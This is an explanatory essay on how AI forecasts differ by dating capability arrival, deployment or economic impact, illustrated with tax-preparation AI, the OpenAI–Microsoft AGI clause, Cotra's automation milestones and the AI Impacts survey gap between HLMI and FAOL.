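# Capability Arrival, Deployment and Economic Impact in AI Milestones

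## The stages between a first demonstration and a changed economy

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work, usually give a date, such as "AGI by 2030". Suppose that in 2030 a company has a system that can do everything a good office worker does, but it costs a thousand dollars an hour to run and nobody outside the company can use it. A forecaster who predicted AGI by 2030 would be right if they meant that the first such system would exist, but wrong if they meant that AI would be doing a large part of the world's office work by then, or that its effect would show in that year's growth figures.

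Six stages lie between the first machine and a change in economic growth figures. The table defines them in the order they usually begin. The dates are invented and show when two imaginary forecasters, Ana and Bram, both expect AI that can do an office worker's job to reach each stage.

| Stage | What it means | Date Ana and Bram expect |
|---|---|---|
| Capability arrival | An AI system does a stated task to a stated standard for the first time, whether or not anyone outside its developer can use it | 2030 |
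| Internal use | The developer uses the system itself, before releasing it or instead of releasing it | 2030 |
| Release | People outside the developer can obtain the system | 2031 |
| Adoption | The share of people or firms that use it at all | Half of firms by 2035 |
| Depth of use | How much of an adopter's work it does | A fifth of office hours by 2040 |
| Economic impact | Deployment causes a measurable change in output, productivity, employment or wages | 2045 |

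Ana publishes "AGI in 2030". Bram, who advises a finance ministry, publishes "transformative AI in 2045", by which he means AI that has visibly changed the economy. Their published dates are fifteen years apart because they refer to different rows, but the two forecasters agree on the date for every row. If firms adopt AI more slowly than expected, only Bram will have to change his published date. A third forecaster who gives 2045 for the first row would have the same date as Bram but disagree with him about almost everything.

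Adoption and depth of use together make up deployment, or how much real work people do with the technology. Both are quantities, so they can be dated only by choosing a threshold. If Bram had chosen a twentieth of office hours instead of a fifth, the date in that row would have been years earlier, even though his beliefs were the same. The deployment lag is the time from capability arrival to a stated level of deployment. In the table, the lag is ten years for a fifth of office hours.

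### In the lab or in the field

In *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab Or In The Field?* (2023), Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, distinguished AGI's arrival in the lab from its arrival in the field. He was responding to a forecast that counted AGI as having arrived only when human-level robots, bodies included, were on sale in mass quantities for less than $25 an hour. That condition would be met only at a late stage of deployment in the field, whereas other people use "AGI" for a single disembodied system that fills a data centre. Newman pointed out that the nuclear age began at a known minute, with the Trinity test of July 1945. He expected AGI to be more like e-commerce, which has no clear starting date.

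He listed ten attributes on which a laboratory system may fall short of a useful one. Seven describe the system: its quality, speed and reliability, how much human help it needs, whether it has learned the particular job, whether it works outside artificial tests, and whether it has a body. The other three are what an hour of its work costs, how many copies the available chips can run, and whether people have adopted it.

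Newman calculated a timeline for one attribute, cost. He used estimates that AI algorithms doubled in efficiency every nine months and that chips gave about 27% more computation per dollar each year. Over two years, the first trend makes a given level of AI about 6.3 times cheaper and the second about 1.6 times, for a combined factor of roughly ten. At that rate, an AGI that cost $1,000 an hour, which Newman called a laboratory curiosity, would take six years to reach $1 an hour. He warned that the trends might slow and that the first AGI might cost more than $1,000 an hour. For several other attributes he had only analogies, such as the thirty years that chess programs took to get from passable amateur to world champion. His view that the whole process would probably take decades is therefore much less well supported than the six-year figure. He advised forecasters to publish "a map of the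 rollout, not a single date".

### A company's tax return

For example, such a map for preparing a company's US tax return includes collecting the documents, entering their contents into tax software, and calculating the result.

Whether AI can do a task depends on the standard for success. In *TaxCalcBench*, Bock, Molisee and colleagues (2025) gave four models all the information for 51 fairly simple personal tax returns and had them do the calculation. The best model got every checked line exactly right on 32% of returns. When the researchers allowed an error of up to $5 a line, the same answers scored 52%. One return failed the strict standard because the model used the tax brackets to calculate a tax of $2,789, while the official lookup table gives $2,792.

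Scores have risen since, though on different tests. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, updated in September 2026, consists of research questions, most of them on corporate tax. The leading model scored 77.64% with partial credit and answered 49.22% of the questions with nothing missing. Forms and filings were among its weakest areas. In DAPLab's *TaxLab*, a Columbia University test on individual returns, the agent must also notice which facts are missing and ask a simulated taxpayer for them. The best model got every key field right in 64% of cases. So by late 2026 AI could produce a draft worth an accountant's review, but could not be relied on to prepare a return that would be filed unread, and these two capabilities have different arrival dates. Cost, which Newman measured, looks low here. The leading model in the Vals test cost about $13 a question, and a model six points behind it cost 32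 cents.

Another weakness of a milestone worded as "the first time", which Newman describes in *Toward Better AI Milestones*, is that the first success may be a fluke. In 1984, a program called Racter "wrote" a published book that interested people only because a computer had produced it. A usable standard for the tax return would state how often the system has to succeed.

Before using a high-scoring tax AI internally, the developer has to connect it to clients' files and tax software, and find accountants who will correct its drafts. Thrive Holdings, an investment company that owns and runs accounting businesses, did this with OpenAI. *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting system, Tax AI, processed 7,000 returns for individuals and trusts in one season within the Crete network of more than thirty accounting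 firms, and that it saved about a third of preparation time and raised throughput by about half. Both figures describe the same gain, since a person who needs two-thirds of the time per return can finish one and a half times as many. Because the team built the tool as the firms' partner, not as a vendor, internal use could continue for years without a release.

To sell such a system, a developer must make it work for customers who have no help from the development team's engineers, which is slow. The Tax AI team needed about six weeks, with substantial oversight from engineers, to reach the point where, for rental income alone, 90% of the values the system entered were correct and it found 90% of the values it should have found. Products have nonetheless reached the market. *CCH Axcess Adds Agentic AI for Tax Preparation* (O'Bannon, 2026) reported one such release in October 2026. For company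 returns, CPA Practice Advisor's *Byron Launches with AI Agents for Business Tax Preparation Workflows* describes agents that carry last year's return and working papers forward into a new workbook, request missing information from the client and pass the result to an accountant for checking. The maker advertises more than 97% accuracy in extracting figures from documents. Even at 97%, a return built on a hundred such figures would contain three errors on average, so an accountant still needs to check it.

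Adoption then depends on whether products meet buyers' conditions. In *AI Tax Prep in 2026*, the accounting firm WCG explains that it turned down one released product because the software could not yet read K-1s, the forms that report each partner's share of a partnership's income and hold much of the firm's difficult work. In Thomson Reuters' *Tax industry trends 2026*, a survey by a company that sells tax software, 96% of professionals said that a tool must protect confidential data before they would trust it with client work, and 41% said they lacked access to AI built for professional use. Practitioners also have legal duties. Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners* reports that the US tax authority, the IRS, told them in June 2026 that AI should augment their judgment and not replace it. They remain fully responsible for the accuracy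 of their work under the same guidance, according to Thomson Reuters' *IRS Office of Professional Responsibility issues guidelines on AI use*.

A firm that has bought the software may still use it for very little. Riccoboni (2026) observes in *When Software Drafts the Tax Position* that firms think far more about choosing a product than about reorganising the work around it. According to *AI can't do accounting*, a supplier's article in Accounting Today, about a quarter of the files that go into a return are emails, client notes and old working papers, and the supplier's first pilot fell short wherever the agent could not see them. Until the firm gives the system access to those files and decides who reviews what, depth of use stays low however many licences it holds. A similar gap between adoption and depth of use appeared across the US economy in August 2024, when 40% of adults used generative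 AI but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, according to figures that Newman quotes in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*.

Economic impact depends on what people do with the time they save. One senior accountant in the Tax AI pilot spent 15 hours on tax preparation, down from 180 the year before. She used some of the time she saved to call every client and some to take on new ones. The new clients' fees count as output, but the calls hardly do if she did not charge for them.

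Economists look for such effects in a few national statistics. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of everything an economy produces in a period, and productivity growth is how fast output per hour of work rises. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined, so it rises when a country gets more from the same workers and equipment. Economists usually use it to measure technology's contribution to growth.

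A large change in one trade can be too small to see in these figures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tax preparation takes 0.3% of a country's working hours, and that every firm adopts AI and saves a third of that time. That frees 0.1% of all hours. If people spend those hours on equally valuable paid work, output rises once, by 0.1%. Spread over five years, the gain adds 0.02 percentage points to annual growth, which is too little for statisticians to detect.

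### Overlaps, differences and dead ends

The stages begin roughly in this order, but they overlap. Tax AI, for example, became more capable through use. When the Crete firms first used it, a quarter of its returns had at least 75% of their fields right. Six weeks later 86% did, because the developers turned the accountants' corrections into tests and fixes. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who divide the process into invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion, expect this kind of feedback to determine the pace in many fields. Newman illustrates their point by contrasting AlphaZero, which became better at chess than any human after three hours of play against itself, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which have needed years of road trials.

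Deployment can even start before the full capability exists. The models that Bock and colleagues tested failed at calculation, but Tax AI passes the values it extracts to a conventional tax engine, so it does not need a language model to calculate. A forecaster waiting for a model that could do the whole job alone would have missed this deployment, which covered 7,000 returns.

These stages also take different amounts of time in each sector and country. An agent that has mastered US tax forms must learn the German tax code before it can prepare a German return, and German firms and authorities will decide for themselves when to trust it. In radiology, a breakthrough in image recognition in 2012 had made little difference to the job market for radiologists by 2023. Newman quotes a practitioner who explains that much of the job is talking to physicians, and that every hospital stores its data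 differently and restricts access to it. Even if AI can both read scans and prepare tax returns in a laboratory, workplaces may adopt the two capabilities decades apart.

Some technologies stop partway through these stages. Developers may keep a system to themselves, buyers may find it too expensive, or regulators may forbid it. Some companies formed to commercialise Hyperloop, a scheme for sending passengers through low-pressure tubes, have shut down. The date of a first demonstration does not show whether the later stages will ever happen.

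### Brooks's time scales

The Hyperloop case comes from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who has long insisted on distinguishing between research, products and deployment at scale. He wrote in a 2018 post quoted by the Los Angeles Times that turning ideas into reality is hard and "turning them into being deployed at scale is even harder". According to his *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically needs twenty years or more to get from a well-engineered product to mass adoption, and hardware needs longer. Reshaping the economy has taken over fifty years of continuous deployment at scale. The remaining time scale is hype, which moves in months and which he thinks people mistake for the others.

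*Deployment at scale takes decades* gives self-driving cars as an example of slow deployment. It describes a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich in 1987, whereas in 2026 Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny share of the city's cars. Another example is a piece of the writer's own research, which he recalls taking thirty years to start becoming practical.

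The durations depend on where the clock starts and stops. Brooks dates Linux, the free operating system, from 1991 and its adoption by Microsoft from 2012, which gives 21 years. Starting instead with Unix, the system Linux copied, gives 43 years, while stopping when every computer science graduate student had heard of Linux gives five. When a reader suggested that AI might shorten the cycle to ten years, Brooks replied that everyone makes the mistake of thinking that this time is different. He may be right, but his examples cannot show it, since none of those technologies could do any of the work of its own adoption. Tax software does not settle the matter either. It went from failing two-thirds of simple returns to commercial release in little more than a year, and Brooks's twenty years begin only at that release.

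## Finding out which event a forecast dates

Brooks's durations changed when he moved the start or end of the clock, and he told his readers where he had put both. Many people who forecast AI do not, so a reader has to work out from the wording which event a date refers to. Five parts of the wording usually settle it:

1. The verb. "Can" points to capability arrival, "does" to deployment and "has caused" to economic impact. "Could readily", as in Tom Davidson's model of AI and growth, is stricter than "can", because it leaves out systems that firms would need years to adapt.
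2. A feasibility clause or a full-use clause. Under a feasibility clause, forecasters date what AI could do and ignore whether anyone has it do so. Surveys of AI researchers attach one to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). Under a full-use clause, forecasters measure a system by the effect it would have if people used it wherever that would be profitable.
3. The cost limit. Without one, a system that costs $1,000 an hour counts as soon as it works.
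4. Who must have access. A system that only its developer can use meets some milestones, while others require a public announcement or a product on sale.
5. The evidence that would settle the matter. This might be a test result, a national statistic or, if the wording is hypothetical, only somebody's estimate.

One way to check which event a forecast dates is to ask whether the date would change if governments banned all commercial use of AI tomorrow but research continued at the same pace. The ban would change a deployment or impact date but not a capability date.

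### One term, several verbs

Sometimes the verb is part of another word. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes a 1997 definition of AGI as systems that are, among other things, "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". "Usable" means "can be used", so a system could qualify before any factory or army had used it.

Writers use different verbs to define "transformative AI", so their definitions can refer to different events. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists several definitions. In Karnofsky's, from 2016, the AI "precipitates" a transition comparable to the industrial revolution, so the transition has to happen for the AI to qualify. Dafoe wrote in 2018 of AI that "could lead to radical changes", which might be true of a system still in a laboratory. Gruetzemacher and colleagues required AI that "significantly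 transforms society" by replacing humans in at least half of economically useful work, which is a threshold for deployment. A forecast of "transformative AI by 2040" that doesn't define the term could therefore refer to the arrival of a capability, its deployment or its economic impact.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Outperform" is harder to classify. Most people read it as describing a capability, in the sense that a chess program outperforms grandmasters even when none of them is playing against it. But it could also describe an economy in which AI is already doing most of the work, and doing it better. The definition has no feasibility clause to decide between these readings, and no cost limit, access condition or test. "Most" could mean most tasks, most jobs or most of what employers pay for.

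People assessing the same model can therefore disagree about whether AGI has arrived. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a longtime AI forecaster, described such a dispute in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. Dean Ball had claimed that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, was basically AGI or at least met OpenAI's definition. Cotra and many others who work on AI risk disagreed.

### The profit threshold in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

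OpenAI and Microsoft used almost the same definition in their 2019 contract, which became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The contract, as quoted in *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, refers to "a highly autonomous system" rather than "systems", so a collection of specialised programs might satisfy the charter but not the contract.

A lot of money depended on these words, because OpenAI could cut off Microsoft's access to its technology if its board determined that it had achieved AGI. The companies added a second definition, "Sufficient AGI", when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*. Microsoft's exclusive rights would end once the board determined that OpenAI's AI could generate the maximum profits its investors were entitled to. Willison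 (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes The Information's report that the definition covered systems with "the ability to generate" those profits, which totaled about $100 billion. Microsoft's share was $92 billion at the time, the same figure as the target return in Microsoft planning documents that came out in court (Bloomberg, *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment*, 2026).

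The words "the ability to" make this a capability milestone, since OpenAI did not have to earn the money or even release the system. The evidence would have been a calculation, using a method that Microsoft had to approve. But the date also depended on competition, because a system can earn less when rivals sell something as good. A competitor's release could therefore have delayed "Sufficient AGI" without any change in OpenAI's own models.

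The Decoder reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed talk of AGI being close as hype and argued that the real test would be world GDP growing by 10% a year. OpenAI's Sam Altman was suggesting at the time that AGI was within sight. Both could have been right, because Altman was talking about a capability and Nadella about an economic impact.

The contract has since changed twice. Under the terms that Microsoft (2025) announced in October 2025, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. The panel's decision now had legal force, but it could come only after OpenAI chose to declare AGI. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that the payments would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer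 applied, and The Decoder also reported that it was gone. The meaning of an older forecast of when OpenAI would "declare AGI" therefore depends on which version of the contract was in force when the forecaster made it.

### How a full-use clause changes the event

In 2020 Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published a report on when transformative AI might arrive. She defined transformative AI as software that "causes a tenfold acceleration" in world economic growth, assuming people use it wherever it would be profitable. Daniel Kokotajlo quotes this definition in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, where he argues that GDP-based measures are a poor guide to AI risk. In a 2022 Future of Life Institute interview, *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Cotra put current growth at 2% to 3% a year, so the accelerated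 rate would be 20% to 30%.

"Causes" suggests that the forecast dates economic impact, but if it assumes that everyone who could profit from the AI uses it, it dates capability arrival. Suppose, with invented dates, that in 2035 a company builds AI that would raise world growth to 30% a year if it were used that widely. Licensing laws keep it out of hospitals, and firms take years to reorganise, so growth does not reach 30% until 2047. The milestone falls in 2035 with the assumption and in 2047 without it. If legislators relaxed the licensing laws early, the 2047 date might become 2042, but the 2035 date would not move.

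The growth might never happen. Cotra explained in the interview that developers might use their systems for other things, such as gaining a military advantage, in which case nobody would observe the full effect. A full-use milestone can therefore pass without showing up in the statistics used to describe it, and people would have to estimate what the AI could have done to decide whether it had passed.

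Such a milestone still comes later than the capability itself, since an AI that costs more than the workers it replaces is not profitable. If the law requires a doctor to sign every prescription, an AI that writes prescriptions saves a hospital less money, and it is also unclear whether "profitable" means profitable under that law. Cotra spoke of selling the systems "in a free market", which suggests she would set such laws aside. She did not specify how long the imaginary buyers would have to build the factories and robots that 30% growth would presumably need.

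Cotra's report gave a 50% chance that by 2050 enough computation would be available to train an AI model the size of a human brain. She used this as a stand-in for the arrival of transformative AI, and by 2022 she had moved her median to 2040. A reader who takes "2050" as the year when growth was supposed to reach 20% or 30% skips two steps: from having enough computation to having the capability, and from having the capability to seeing its effect on growth.

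### Milestones in world output and on Metaculus

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used world output to define takeoff, the period of rapid change around human-level AI. In Kokotajlo's summary, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before the start of the first one-year doubling. This is an economic impact milestone because it refers to actual output, not what AI could produce if it were used. It is also demanding, since output takes about 23 years to double at 3% annual growth, and doubling in four years requires about 19%. At Nadella's 10%, output would double in a little over seven years.

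Christiano's definition concerns the order of two events, so a forecaster can answer with a probability instead of a date. Delays in deployment can change the answer. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* mentions the view that governments will stop all but the most politically disruptive AI from bringing innovation to fields such as housing and medicine. Suppose they do this while AI improves steadily for ten years. Output stays close to its old trend until the systems are powerful enough to get around the barriers, then doubles within a year. This would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, even though the technology improved gradually.

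Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, has questions about both capability and economic impact. Two of its best-known questions ask when the first "weakly general" AI and the first "general" AI will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". These questions date capability, but the public must know about the system, even if it doesn't have access to it, so a secretive developer could delay both dates. In early 2026, the forecasts were February 2028 for the weaker version and July 2033 for the stronger one, according to *Futures of Intelligence* (2026). Part of the gap comes from the tests, since the stronger version requires, among other things, enough robotic skill to assemble a model car from instructions. The Metaculus questions on economic growth depend on published output figures, so they date economic impact.

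### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In spring 2026, Cotra set out a different kind of milestone in "Six milestones for AI automation", a post in Planned Obsolescence. These milestones depend on what would happen to a sector's output if all the humans, or all the AIs, disappeared from it. She warned that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition "can easily double or triple your median forecast".

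Adequacy is the first point at which the sector would still produce something without humans, however slowly. Parity is the first point at which losing the AIs would slow the sector down more than losing the humans would. At supremacy, removing the humans would raise productivity. Chess has already reached supremacy, because someone who wanted to win as many games as possible per dollar would do best with unaided computers.

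Suppose an AI laboratory would lose 60% of its progress without its AIs and 95% without its staff. It has passed adequacy but not parity. If it would later lose 80% without the AIs and 70% without the staff, it will have passed parity. The two losses need not add up to 100%, because people and machines make each other more productive. Cotra gives the example of farming, which has not reached adequacy. Yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machinery, but they would fall by 100% without people.

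She applies the three thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything from chip factories to power plants, giving the six milestones of the title. The six do not all mark the same stage. In AI research, adequacy is a capability milestone, and it might pass unnoticed because no company would hand its research over to AIs that could barely do it. Parity depends partly on how heavily researchers use AIs. If they had excellent AIs but hardly used them, losing the AIs would have little effect on their work, so slow uptake inside the laboratories could delay parity.

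Even adequacy in AI production requires robots and other machines to be in place. Cotra expects that, after AI reaches supremacy in research, the production milestones will mainly depend on rolling out AI and manufacturing enough machines. They are therefore mainly deployment milestones, although they have the same names as the research ones. Her earlier milestone, in *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), also combines capability and deployment. It is an AI population that "could" survive and grow without humans, which she thinks is plausible within five to ten years. The word "could" suggests a capability, but the machines that would maintain the power plants have to exist. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee), the journalist Timothy B. Lee says this might never happen.

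Cotra expected adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines* gives early 2030 as her date for research parity and early 2031 as the median from Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. The Redwood piece put the chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 at just under 30%.

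### When "timelines" meant economic growth

In a 2025 podcast on AGI timelines, two researchers at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimated when US economic growth would exceed 5% a year, which is an economic impact milestone. Ege Erdil's median was about 2055 to 2060 and Matthew Barnett's was about 2035 to 2040. Erdil also required the growth to last several years in a row. This condition matters because US output grew by about 6% in 2021 as the economy recovered from the pandemic.

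Erdil also gave a date for AI that could do any job people can do remotely. It was about 2055, close to his date for growth, so he did not expect capable AI to arrive soon and be deployed slowly, as the growth date alone might suggest. He had moved this date earlier, from about 2064, partly because AI had improved at mathematics faster than he expected. It was still late because he thought AI lacked agency, the ability to plan and carry out ordinary tasks. Models at the time could solve olympiad problems but failed simple planning puzzles. Barnett thought developers might fix this within years.

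So their twenty-year disagreement was largely about technology, even though they expressed it in terms of growth. The wording of a milestone shows which event a forecaster is dating but not why they expect it late. To learn why, a reader needs the same person's date for an earlier stage. Barnett also gave a date for a later and larger effect, growth of 30%, which he put about twenty years away. He thought even human-level AI would have only a 70% to 80% chance of producing it.

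### The definitions compared

The third column of the table lists what could delay each date if the technology developed exactly as forecasters expect.

| Definition | Stage dated | What could delay the date | Forecast, and when the forecaster gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter: AGI | Capability arrival, on the usual reading | Nothing | Ball thought a model had met it by January 2026 |
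| OpenAI and Microsoft: "Sufficient AGI" | Capability arrival, judged by potential profit | Competition; Microsoft rejecting the calculation | No longer applies (April 2026) |
| Nadella: 10% world growth | Economic impact | Slow adoption; regulation | None |
| Cotra: transformative AI | Capability arrival at a profitable cost | Nothing, if "profitable" ignores existing laws | 2040 (2022) |
| Christiano: slow takeoff | Economic impact, as the order of two events | Regulation, which could also make the takeoff count as fast | A probability, not a date |
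| Metaculus: general AI | Capability arrival, with a public announcement | Secrecy; nobody running the tests | July 2033 (early 2026) |
| Erdil and Barnett: US growth above 5% | Economic impact | Slow adoption; regulation | 2055–2060 and 2035–2040 (2025) |
| Cotra: adequacy in AI research | Capability arrival | Nothing | Within a couple of years (spring 2026) |
| Cotra: parity in AI research | Capability arrival and depth of use | Researchers using AI less than they could | Early 2030 (spring 2026) |
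| Cotra: supremacy in AI research | Capability arrival and depth of use | Laboratories keeping work organised around people | Within a year of parity (spring 2026) |

### Common misreadings

The most common mistake is to treat a capability date as a prediction about the economy. People often make it when they offer to bet against a forecast. Suppose one person gives a 25% chance that by 2027 AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of office jobs, and another offers to bet that office employment will not have collapsed by then. AI could reach that level by 2027 and the first person could still lose the bet, because employers may take years to use it.

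Paraphrases can cause the same mistake by dropping "can" or "the ability to". Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* described the contract's threshold as OpenAI "generating at least $100 billion in profits", and the writer assumed this meant annual profits. The reported wording required only the ability to generate that amount, in total rather than per year. A surprising definition in a news story is worth checking against the verbs in the original.

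People also make the opposite mistake and treat an impact date as a claim about what AI can do. They then cite a benchmark score to refute a prediction about growth in 2055, such as Erdil's. The score is relevant, since Erdil changed his dates because of progress in mathematics, but it is evidence about only one of the things that have to happen before growth rises.

Two forecasts can use the same word for different events. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo's median for "takeoff", meaning full automation of AI research, is the end of 2028. Christiano's takeoff concerns world output. Subtracting a date for one from a date for the other, or averaging the two, therefore gives a meaningless number.

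Finally, readers may mistake a new definition for a change of mind, usually when someone plots a forecaster's dates on one line over the years. Cotra's median for transformative AI moved from 2050 to 2040 in two years. In the 2022 interview, she said the largest reason was a new view of what AI would need to be able to do. She had come to think that AI that was very good at programming might be enough to start the transformation, because it could speed up AI research. She added that, in some sense, "I lowered my bar for what transformative even means".

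## Reading survey answers when two dates are far apart

A feasibility clause should settle which event a forecast dates, but only if respondents follow it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., final version October 2025) reports an October 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Together, the respondents gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2116.

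Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption," so neither asked how long the economy would need to put the machines to work. Many readers nonetheless take the 69 years between the two dates as that lag. A trade-press report, PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, describes the later date as "highlighting a long lag between technical feasibility and societal transformation".

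### The two questions

HLMI arrives "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". FAOL arrives when, for any occupation, "machines could be built" to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions told respondents to ignore anything for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

Under these definitions, FAOL should not come after HLMI. An occupation is either a set of tasks or one large task, so machines that can do every task can do every job. FAOL's condition that machines "could be built" is also weaker, since it can be met before anyone has built them. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the paper on the first survey, calls the FAOL question "logically similar" to the HLMI question. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes it more strongly,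 as "worded to be logically equivalent".

In all three surveys the answers nevertheless put FAOL much later:

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years | 10% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 | 2025 | 2036 | 11 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 2029 | 2050 | 21 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 2027 | 2037 | 10 |

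The gap at 50% has always exceeded sixty years, but the gap at 10% has never been much more than twenty. If respondents had expected AI to need a fixed 69 years to spread, the two gaps for 2023 would be the same size. The table does not rule out a belief in slow adoption, because a lag of very uncertain length could produce a gap that widens like this. But 69 years is the distance between the two curves only at 50%, and the distance varies at other probabilities.

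AI Impacts randomly assigned the HLMI and FAOL questions to different people, so no respondent stated a 69-year gap. The published figures rest on 1,714 answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL.

### Where the year 2116 comes from

Each respondent gave three points, such as a 10% chance within 20 years, 50% within 60 and 90% within 100. The researchers fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's points. If F<sub>i</sub>(t) is the chance that respondent i gives to the milestone arriving by year t, the group's forecast is the average over all n respondents:

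F(t) = (F<sub>1</sub>(t) + F<sub>2</sub>(t) + … + F<sub>n</sub>(t)) / n

The headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%.

When opinion is split, the year in which the average probability passes 50% can be one that hardly anyone believes in. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers and found that FAOL respondents were extremely polarised. For 2080 and 2100, one large cluster gave probabilities near zero and another gave probabilities near 100%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six people out of ten are sure all jobs will be automatable by 2060 and four are sure it will not happen before 2200. The average passes 50% by 2060. If two of the six change sides, it passes 50% only after 2200. The real answers were less extreme, but polarisation may help explain why the FAOL date moved 48 years between 2022 and 2023 while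 the HLMI date moved 13.

Many of the FAOL respondents were also asked only for probabilities 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so they gave no answer for any year close to 2116. The last year they considered was 2073, and their median answer for it was 10%. The probabilities for later years come from the fitted curves.

### Possible explanations

Only the HLMI questions included the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so people answering about FAOL may have allowed for wars or other disasters. With the original method, Adamczewski puts the 20% date for FAOL at 2051, when the chance of HLMI is already above 50%. By a rough calculation, if the assumption about disruption were the only difference between the questions, FAOL respondents would have needed to put about a 60% chance on a disaster that delayed AI past 2051. That seems far too high, especially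 as the FAOL question didn't mention disasters.

The word "task" may better explain the gap. Respondents may have taken it to mean something short and well specified, like copying figures from a client's documents into tax software, and taken "occupation" to mean everything an accountant is responsible for, including duties nobody wrote down. Some may also have thought of tasks as mental work and of occupations as including physical work. If so, they did expect a long gap, but it was between two capabilities and had nothing to do with adoption.

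One result from the first survey fits this explanation. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the median respondent gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years, but gave the same chance of automating the job of AI researcher within 50 years. Machines that can do every task can do AI research, so the second date should not be later than the first. Asking about one job was enough to produce this inconsistency, without any mention of "full automation of labor".

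The order of the questions may also have mattered. Before estimating a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then named a job they thought would be among the last to become automatable, and estimated a date for that too. In 2023 the largest group of answers (91) fell into the "computer and mathematical" category, which covers the respondents' own work. In 2016 the median estimate for the hardest job was 100 years, and someone who has just given that answer can hardly answer 40 years for all jobs. The HLMI group was not asked to name a hardest job.

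AI Impacts concluded in 2016 that asking about specific jobs "massively changes" the forecasts. The comparison doesn't quite show that, because the people who were asked about specific jobs then gave dates for all occupations (FAOL), not all tasks (HLMI). To separate the two effects, the survey would have needed a group that dated HLMI after the job questions, or FAOL without them. Some answers were also careless. The 2016 median for all jobs was 90 years, ten years sooner than for the last job to be automated, which is impossible if the same people answered both questions consistently.

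Finally, some respondents may have pictured adoption despite being told to think of feasibility. "Full automation of labor" sounds like an economy in which nobody works. The instruction came with the definition of a single automatable occupation, several questions before the ones about FAOL. In its questionnaire, AI Impacts (2022) defined FAOL as all occupations being automatable, but then asked how likely it was that FAOL "will happen" within a given time, which suggests deployment.

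Even if some respondents read the question as asking about adoption, the 69-year gap would still not be a sound estimate of the deployment lag, because the 2116 date would mix forecasts of feasibility and use in unknown proportions. The questionnaire had an optional box for comments on how respondents had interpreted the questions, and those comments might show how common the adoption reading was. According to Grace's *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the team had also tested the questions on people who explained aloud how they understood them. Such tests make a gross misunderstanding less likely, but the gap appeared anyway.

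Grace and colleagues write of the 2023 gap, "We do not know what accounts for this gap in forecasts." They reason that if HLMI and FAOL are the same event, the gap must be a framing effect, meaning that the wording changed the answers. They leave open whether respondents saw the two as less closely connected, and whether the missing assumption or the earlier job questions made a substantial difference. Given the AI-researcher result, the most likely main cause is the contrast between tasks and jobs, which the order of the questions may have strengthened. Adoption may also have added to the gap, but nobody has measured by how much.

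It is also unclear which date better reflects what the researchers believe about AI. A third estimate comes from survey questions about how far respondents' own research areas had progressed towards human-level performance while they worked in them. If progress continued at a constant rate, the median answer implies human-level performance in 19 years. That is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL, although reaching human level in separate research areas is not the same as reaching it in every task.

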